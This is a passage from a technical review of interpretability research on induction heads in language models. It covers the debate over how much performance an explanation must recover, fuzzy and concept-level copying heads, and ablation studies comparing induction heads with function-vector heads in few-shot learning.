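Nanda's claim was more modest than the one Shlegeris attacked. Nanda didn't think induction heads only do induction, or that their mechanism is clean, and listed variants such as long prefixes and choosing between several earlier matches. Nanda thought the heads rule out the possibility that models are incomprehensible inside, and may also be evidence against the hope that models are very tidy.

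### How much would be enough?

Much of the disagreement was about how much of a model's performance an explanation should account for. Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4 when measured from a baseline model whose outputs have been averaged away. By this measure, an explanation could account for most of GPT-4's performance without explaining anything that makes it more capable than GPT-2. Greenblatt estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce the model to the level of GPT-3.5, and suggested a threshold of about 99% for large models.

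Nanda called this "a compelling point" but doubted that anyone could reach 99%, or needed to. A model might consist of many dull heuristics that interact in complicated ways, and any ablation puts it in states that never occur in normal use, so the test itself could cause some of the lost performance. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this, since it is simpler to suppose that the explanation is wrong in some important way. Redwood's induction results partly support both views. The previous-token head's misplaced exceptions look like an artifact of the test, but the simple account left out the longer prefixes.

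In the comments, John Wentworth argued that researchers should keep studying whatever remains unexplained until they reach 99%. Rohin Shah replied that with existing methods this means including a large fraction of the model, which defeats the purpose of finding a small circuit. The jump from 76% to 91% is a small example, since it came from leaving four heads untouched. Nanda's best example of a well-understood head, which suppresses the copying of earlier tokens in GPT-2 small, is also only partly explained. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect across ordinary text, but a more specific version recovered only 30–40%.

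Demanding 99% makes sense when certifying that nothing dangerous is hidden in a powerful model, but it is a strange standard for judging whether a two-head circuit fairly describes a head in a toy model. In the toy model, the evidence favors "mostly true but missing details" as a description of what the heads do on text that suits induction. The strict mechanism is a good first sketch of how they do it, but it leaves out more than details.

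In his 2024 reading list, Nanda still recommends the 2021 paper as a classic and advises readers to study its induction circuit closely. After Shlegeris objected that many people take the induction hypothesis to be stronger than the evidence supports, Nanda added a caveat that the paper "somewhat overstates" how fully researchers can understand tiny attention-only models. Shlegeris agreed that the idealized algorithm is worth thinking through, but maintained that it "isn't much of what those heads are actually doing". He may be right about the strict algorithm on all text, but on the tokens Redwood tested, the version that reached 89% still has a head that finds an earlier match and copies what came next.

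## What does a high induction score show about a head in a larger model?

In larger models, researchers still identify induction heads mostly by score. Olsson and colleagues' 2022 definition required both prefix matching and copying, but many later papers measure only prefix matching. Crosbie and Shutova defend this in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), arguing that high prefix-matching scores are specific to induction heads, whereas less relevant heads often copy strongly.

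The choice matters because the two tests pick out mostly different heads. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads, so about 51 are in the top 5% on each score. Only seven are in the top 5% on both, according to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026). If the scores were unrelated, about two or three would be in both groups by chance. A high induction score therefore often means only that a head attends to the right place in repeated text, whatever it writes afterwards.

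Heads with high induction scores do matter for repetition. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. Five of the models clearly favored the word that had followed it in the list, while the two Llama models hardly did. Ablating the 100 heads with the highest induction scores greatly weakened this preference, while ablating 100 random heads usually strengthened it.

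Even on repeated text, a high score doesn't show how a head finds its match. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated three scrambled versions of a line of Shakespeare in random order. Most of the induction heads they examined in Qwen2.5-1.5B favored earlier matches from the same version. A head that finds matches using only the current token couldn't do this.

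Variengien suspected that some heads copy random text only because it doesn't trigger their other behaviors. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that heads that match prefixes strongly on random sequences behave similarly on well-formed input. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison counts only literal matches, so it can't show what else the heads do.

### A head that matches rhymes

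In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial Anthropic model, as it processed ordinary text. Their tool breaks down what a head reads and writes into features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable properties, such as "the current token is a newline".

One of the heads matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". Literal induction can't explain this, because "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The strongest match in the QK circuit is between a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a newline that follows an "ee" sound. Only this matching, which determines where the head attends, is fuzzy. The OV circuit works as it would in a literal induction head, reading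 a newline and raising the probability of a newline.

Olsson and colleagues had relied mainly on attention patterns and output scores as evidence of fuzzy matching in large models. Luger and colleagues supplied much of the evidence missing in 2023 by finding the matching and the copying inside a head of a commercial model. Their result also counts against pointer arithmetic in this example, because the key encodes the sound of the preceding word, not a position.

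The analysis still doesn't establish the two-head mechanism. Something earlier in the model must have detected the sound of "dream" and moved that information to the newline. A previous-token head could have moved it, but the analysis starts with the feature already there and doesn't trace its origin. The detailed breakdown also covers only one pair of tokens, and no figure comparable to Redwood's 35% shows how much of what the head does is explained.

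Luger and colleagues did trace K-composition for a different head, which tends to attend to places that don't belong together. They gave it 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features for Zambia at the position of the "a". The later head read those features through its keys. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. So K-composition can occur in a large model, but in this case neither head was doing induction.

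HeadVis has its own induction score, measured on ordinary text instead of random tokens. It averages a head's attention over cases where the same token has occurred before, so it misses matches between "gleam" and "dream". Other fuzzy heads in the model match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Many induction heads in early layers copy literally, while many in the middle layers do fuzzier matching, so a low score is weak evidence that a middle-layer head doesn't do induction.

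Two more heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 support Variengien's warning about narrow tests. Earlier research had found that one of them helps track line width. On ordinary text, it also attends between the pieces of long words, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". It attends strongly to the "1" only for the years 1000 to 1986, a limit the researchers discovered only by trying each year in turn. The other head had appeared to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is the head's one general job, though they aren't fully convinced. The narrow tests missed two unrelated jobs of the first head and probably detected only one instance of the second head's broader job.

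### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A model can also copy a whole word at once. Suppose a random text contains "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and the text then repeats up to just before that word. A head that copies single tokens should help predict "w", while one that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues used this difference to separate the two kinds of head. They took each head's output at the position before "w", inserted it into a version of the text with nothing to copy, and measured how much more likely "ax" became after "w". They used the name "concept induction heads" for the heads that increased this likelihood the most. They identified token induction heads with a similar test on random tokens, which measured the effect on the very next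 token.

In Llama-2-7b, a token head about to copy "windowpane" attends to its first token, "window", while a concept head attends to its last, "ane". The usual prefix-matching score measures attention to the first token, so it mainly picks out the token heads. But some heads attend to both tokens, and the translation head that Olsson and colleagues described had a very high prefix-matching score.

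Ablation showed that token heads and concept heads have different functions. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list, in which each word was a copy, translation, synonym or antonym of the corresponding word in the first. Without its top token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense tokens, but it could still translate. Removing its top concept heads instead lowered its accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens. Neither ablation much reduced its ability to copy English words, which either group of heads can do. Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

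With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy. For example, it turned "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b similarly rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

These experiments support reading a high score as a sign of verbatim copying. But the score can miss important heads, since those that matter most for translation in these models are mostly not the ones that score highest.

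### Do induction heads drive few-shot learning?

Crosbie and Shutova ran the kind of ablations that the 2022 paper lacked for large models, and measured few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one set of tasks, the model labels letter sequences "Foo" if they follow a pattern, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, the labels depend on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

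They replaced the outputs of the top 1% of heads by prefix-matching score, about ten heads in Llama-3-8B, with average values. In a separate experiment, they only stopped these heads from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Intact model | Top 1% of heads ablated | Induction pattern blocked in those heads | Random 1% ablated |
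|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 86.5% |
| Center-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 56.5% | 74.6% |
| Word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |

On the word task, accuracy fell to 69.4% only when the researchers ablated a larger share of heads, 3%. On more conventional language tasks, they measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In a task that involved judging whether a sentence is subjective, ablating the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of the improvement, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%.

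Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing induction heads with a rival, function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "give the capital of this country". Researchers can extract it from a few heads and add it to the model's activations, and the model will then do the task without seeing any useful examples. To find the heads that carry it, Yin and Steinhardt used a method from earlier work:

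1. Average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that "France" might go with "Cairo" and the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The mean rise over prompts and tasks is the head's function-vector score.

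They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function-vector score, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still related, because in most models the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the highest-scoring induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

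To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it badly. But when measured by token-loss difference, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as the models grew.

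### Why the ablations disagree

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their results conflict with earlier work. Olsson and colleagues measured token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, earlier ablations didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads, and some of the evidence came from small models. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important. But Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, in models of 8 and 20 billion parameters, so of the three reasons, only the overlap between the two kinds of head can explain the conflict with their results.

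Blocking the induction pattern doesn't rule out this explanation. In the letter tasks, it stopped heads from attending to earlier labels, newlines and colons, which would also have deprived a function-vector head of its input if that head gathers information about the task from the labels.

Another possible reason is that the tasks differ. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the right answer is one of a few labels already in the prompt, so copying can produce it, while many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks need a word that isn't there. Yin and Steinhardt didn't rerun the Foo and Bar tasks while sparing function-vector heads, so induction heads may still matter where the answer is available to copy. Because they spared heads that score highly on both measures, we also can't tell whether induction is part of how those heads help.

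The main result has held up in newer models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and two variants. One variant had grown during training by duplicating blocks of layers, and the other ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction heads more for token-loss difference. But larger ablations of induction heads hurt both measures more in the two variants than in the ordinary model, so the importance of induction heads depends partly on how a model is built.

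Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in a text. Beyond the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads stayed roughly level, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. This helps explain why the two measures give different results, because an ablation that raises the loss equally at the 50th and 500th tokens leaves the token-loss difference unchanged, however large the increase.

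### What happens when training changes

Ablations test a finished model, so they can't show whether induction heads were needed earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no heads change from function-vector to induction. They conjecture that learning induction first helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

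Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link by training a 1-billion-parameter model in a way that discouraged copying. They left out of the loss every token the model could have predicted by literal induction, which was 31.7% of tokens. This cut accuracy at repeating random sequences by 66% compared with an ordinary model, and the model developed fewer and weaker induction heads.

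The two models scored nearly the same on 34 few-shot tasks that require new answers instead of copied ones, at 19.5% for the altered model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. The altered model also still developed function-vector heads. This is good evidence that such abilities don't need a normal surge of induction heads, but it doesn't show that they could develop without any induction, because the altered model retained some.

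The experiment also casts doubt on the jump in token-loss difference that had made induction heads look so important. When Şahin and colleagues measured only texts where literal induction could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the ordinary model no longer had a sudden jump. Much of the original jump therefore seems to come from the model learning to copy.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, defend the original hypothesis. They estimated which training texts contribute most to the formation of induction heads, many of them repetitive LaTeX or XML, and retrained small models with those texts removed or duplicated. Removing the texts delayed the formation of induction heads, duplicating them sped it up, and in-context learning changed in the same direction. They call this direct causal evidence. But changing the training text could also affect in-context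 learning in ways that don't involve induction heads. The retrained models also had at most 160 million parameters, and in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction directly. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on text mixed with short snippets, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Other versions reversed the second half or mixed the two directions. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

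In the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did clearly better than the one trained with snippets on a set of simple function tasks, such as capitalizing a word. Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't make the model depend on it. The smaller models support this, but the largest size is a poor example because the model trained only on natural text also had higher peak induction scores.

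Sabry and Belz's ablations show that induction heads affected performance. Removing the top 2% in each layer cut the 1-billion-parameter natural-text model's score on the function tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. The drop was 14.5% in the model trained on repeated snippets. Because they ranked heads by induction score without excluding function-vector heads, these figures have the same ambiguity as Crosbie and Shutova's.

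The paper also shows that the definitions are still being confused. Sabry and Belz introduce the induction head as "a two-head circuit", citing Olsson and colleagues, but then identify individual heads by their copying behavior, without checking whether a previous-token head feeds them. Crosbie and Shutova had been more careful, explaining in a footnote that they use "induction heads" to mean heads defined by their behavior, and that "a true induction head must be verified mechanistically".
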